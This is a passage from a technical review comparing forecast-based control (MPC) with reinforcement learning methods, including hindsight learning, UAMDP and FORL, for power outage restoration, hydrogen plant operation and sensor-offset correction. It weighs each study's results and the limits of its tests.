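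As forecast error rose from zero to 25%, MPC's score fell by 36% and the two-hour learner's by 12%. The two scored the same at 5% error, and all four learners outscored MPC at 15% error and above.

The table has no error bars, and luck in training seems to affect the scores. The one-hour learner scored 16.63 at 10% error and 18.63 at 15%, although worse forecasts should not help. Differences of up to 2 points may therefore mean little, including MPC's lead with perfect forecasts and the two-hour learner's lead at 10% error. At 25%, however, the one-hour and two-hour learners led by almost 4 points. The choice of learning method mattered even more than the forecasts. Of two other standard methods, PPO scored between −39 and −5, and DDPG scored between 6 and 11.

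When forecast errors were large, the learners performed worse with longer forecasts, even though a six-hour forecast contains the one-hour forecast. The best possible policy could ignore the extra hours, so the drop in performance must come from training. Six hours of forecasts for two plants contain 144 numbers, compared with 24 for one hour, and the learner has to identify which are unreliable.

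Both outage studies trained and tested each network at the same error level, so they do not show how a network trained at 5% error would perform at 25%. The trust parameter in linear control, by contrast, adapts to an unknown error during operation. Neither study included a version of MPC that plans for many possible wind outcomes, so the results show that learning how forecasts err is better than ignoring the errors, but not that it is better than planning with the same knowledge.

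The 2026 study proposes a network that learns from 32 simulated outages with different loads, then adapts to a new one in two to four practice runs. In 15 test outages, it restored 96% of the load on average, compared with 82% for MPC, and shortened the average interruption from 185 to 135 minutes. The table of error levels covers only the simpler learner, so it does not show how well this network performs as forecasts get worse.

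### A hydrogen plant with and without forecasts

MPC performed best of four controllers in a September 2026 comparison. Valiyev (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems*, simulated one week at a plant that makes hydrogen with solar and grid electricity and can store both electricity and hydrogen. MPC and one learner received the same noisy 12-hour forecasts of sunshine, electricity prices and hydrogen demand. A second learner received no forecasts, and the fourth controller followed fixed rules.

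Since MPC and the first learner have the same information, any difference in their results comes from how they use it. The two learners share a training method and its settings, so comparing them is meant to show how much forecasts help a learner.

MPC earned the highest profit and sold nearly all the hydrogen it produced. The fixed rules sold only about 80% of theirs and bought a lot of electricity from the grid. The learner without forecasts also sold nearly all of its hydrogen, but it produced less than MPC and hardly used the battery. In the detailed results, Valiyev describes the learner with forecasts as timing its decisions better and earning close to MPC's profit, but concludes that it did not consistently beat the learner without forecasts. The simulation covered only one week, which is too short to settle whether forecasts improved the learner.

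No controller violated the constraints, because MPC includes the equipment's limits in its optimization and a correction step makes the learners' choices feasible. Valiyev reports no computing times, but they would matter little here because each controller has an hour to make a decision.

The forecast errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0\sqrt{1+0.8\delta}$ at $\delta$ hours ahead. For a 300 kW solar plant, this is about 13 kW one hour ahead and 33 kW twelve hours ahead. But the simulated solar power follows a fixed daily and weekly curve, with random variation of at most 9 kW, so a controller that memorized the curve would predict better than the forecasts. The same is true of demand, which varies around its curve by 0.25 kg per hour, while the forecast is off by 0.67 kg per hour even one hour ahead. Only the occasional price spikes can't be predicted from the time of day and day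 of the week.

The learner without forecasts also does not see the time of day. The other learner can use its forecasts to infer the rough time as well as to anticipate price spikes, and the comparison does not separate these two benefits. It also does not separate the value of the information from the difficulty of learning from up to 36 additional inputs. Adding a third learner that sees the time of day but no forecasts would separate some of these effects.

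MPC performed better here than in the outage tests, probably for two reasons. A wrong forecast does less harm, because the plant can buy electricity from the grid and loses only the sale if it runs short of hydrogen. The noise also appears to be new every hour, so replanning averages out some of it. In the outage tests, an error in the forecast for a given hour persisted until that hour was near.

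### Training on past inputs instead of forecasting them

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, make a theoretical case against forecasting first and optimizing afterwards. They consider systems where the only unknowns are outside inputs that the controller cannot influence, such as wind or customer requests. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for the next input are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones in total variation, and each step earns between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy that is optimal under the forecasts then loses at most

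$$2T^2\varepsilon$$

compared with the best policy. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the next input's probabilities can distort the estimated return by up to about $T\varepsilon$, because the whole remaining return may depend on that input. This can happen at each of the $T$ steps, which gives $T^2\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 arises because the calculation may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

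For an outage of 72 steps, a 1% error gives a bound on the loss of about 104, which is more than the 72 that the controller could earn in total. Keeping the bound below a tenth of that total would require an error below 0.07%.

Total variation exaggerates small forecast errors. If MPC treats a forecast of 200 kW as certain and the true output could be anything near that value, the distance is 1, the largest possible, even if the forecast is never off by more than a kilowatt. The bound is therefore of little use for the outage and hydrogen tests. An example from Sinclair and colleagues shows that even large errors can be harmless. If either of two computers can handle all incoming work, it is best to use only one, however badly the operator predicts the arrivals, although a planner with wrong forecasts might still use both.

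Their alternative, hindsight learning, does not use a forecaster. It runs the current policy on a recorded series of inputs. At each state, an optimizer given the rest of the series calculates the best return still possible after each action. The network then learns to choose the action for which this return is highest on average over many recorded series. In operation, the network uses neither future inputs nor an optimizer.

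The method compares all actions under the same inputs, which can remove a lot of noise. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with a sailor choosing between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which has probability 0.49, the first route takes 100 and the second takes 1. In a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The second route is better by 48 on average. But in this example the wind that slows one route speeds up the other, so comparing both routes on every trip gives the same precision as sailing each of them half the time. The comparison becomes more precise when the same conditions slow both routes, which Sinclair and colleagues expect to be typical.

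Knowing the future also makes some actions look better than they are. Suppose an operator can sell stored energy now for 6, or keep it and choose tomorrow between two markets, one of which will pay 10 and the other nothing. In hindsight, keeping the energy is worth 10, because the optimization uses tomorrow's prices to choose the market. The operator has to guess, so keeping it is worth 5 on average. A policy trained on hindsight values would keep the energy and earn 1 less on average than by selling now.

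Sinclair and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. With $N$ recorded series, their bound on the loss has one term that grows as $T/\sqrt{N}$ and another that adds up the bias over all steps. More data shrink only the first term, and in some problems the method's loss provably grows in proportion to $T$. Restoring power could be such a problem, because optimizing with hindsight reveals how much battery charge will be needed later and so may overestimate the value of supplying another load now.

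Hindsight learning did well in tests where this bias was small or unknown. In a hiring problem with 100 candidates, it came within 2.6% of the optimal policy after seeing a single past series, and ordinary Q-learning came within 3.7%. With 10 candidates, the gaps were 2.1% and 25.1%. In a simulated data centre with 80 physical machines, hindsight learning needed 4.3 fewer machines than the standard allocation rule, and perfect foresight would have saved at most 5.0. The ordinary reinforcement learners needed more machines than the rule. On records from five real clusters, hindsight learning improved on the rule by only 0.1% to 0.7%, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

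These experiments support training on past inputs. They compare hindsight learning with simple rules and other learners, but not with a controller that forecasts and then optimizes, so the case against forecasting still depends on the worst-case bound.

### Keeping the forecast's uncertainty

A controller can also keep the forecast and account for its uncertainty. *UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) uses a forecaster that returns a probability distribution instead of a single number. The controller maintains a probability distribution over hidden features of the system and samples one plausible version of the system from it at the start of each episode. It searches a few steps ahead in that version and ranks actions by their conditional value at risk. It updates the distribution over hidden features after each new observation.

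In the outage example, supplying the extra kilowatt is worthwhile on average if the chance of having to drop it is below 46%. For a controller that optimizes only for the worst 20% of outcomes, the chance must be below about 9%. Both decisions depend on this probability, which a single-valued forecast does not provide.

Koren and colleagues tested their method on share trading and clothing inventory. It reduced forecast errors by up to 25% compared with strong deep-learning methods. In trading, it raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.54 to 1.74, and roughly halved the largest loss from a peak. These gains reflect both better forecasts and more cautious planning. They are encouraging for power systems, where a few bad outcomes also account for most of the cost, but the method still needs to be tested on them.

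Even with exact calculations, the method can do worse on average than a controller that knows the true system. Koren and colleagues state that it does as well, but the machine from the first section is a counterexample. With the same beliefs as before, a 0.6 chance that the breakdown probability is 0.05 and a 0.4 chance that it is 0.15, running every day earns 4.6 on average. Drawing one value from these beliefs and acting on it means running 60% of the time and servicing 40%, which earns 3.96. Knowing the true value would earn 5.4.

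### Forecasting a hidden sensor error

Forecasts can also help when the controller's observations contain an unknown error. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called FORL, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset with accurate observations. When the policy is used, every observation is off by an unknown amount that stays the same during an episode and changes between episodes, as with a sensor that needs daily calibration.

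FORL uses a general-purpose time-series model to forecast the offset from past offsets, and a generative model to infer the agent's possible positions from its movements. A constant offset does not distort these movements. For example, if an agent in a maze goes north for three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. For each coordinate, FORL picks the forecast sample that best matches one of the possible positions.

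The offsets in the tests came from five real time series. In a medium-sized maze, the average score was 10.0 without any correction, 37.2 with the forecast alone and 74.1 with FORL. In a larger maze with one of the series, however, the forecast alone reduced the score from 16.2 to 2.4, while FORL reached 42.9. Across eight tasks and five series, correcting with the forecast alone lowered the score in six of the 40 combinations, all with the same two series.

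FORL had the highest average score in every task, which suggests that it helps to check a forecast against what happens during the episode. Part of the gain needs no forecast, because when the agent had no record of past offsets, using its movements alone raised the average score by 151% over no correction.

Offsets drawn from real time series change more realistically than Gaussian noise, but adding them to positions in a maze is still artificial. The main tests also assume that the true offsets become known after a certain number of episodes and that the system behaves as it did in training. A wind farm with a miscalibrated sensor might meet both conditions, but one with worn turbine blades would not meet the second.
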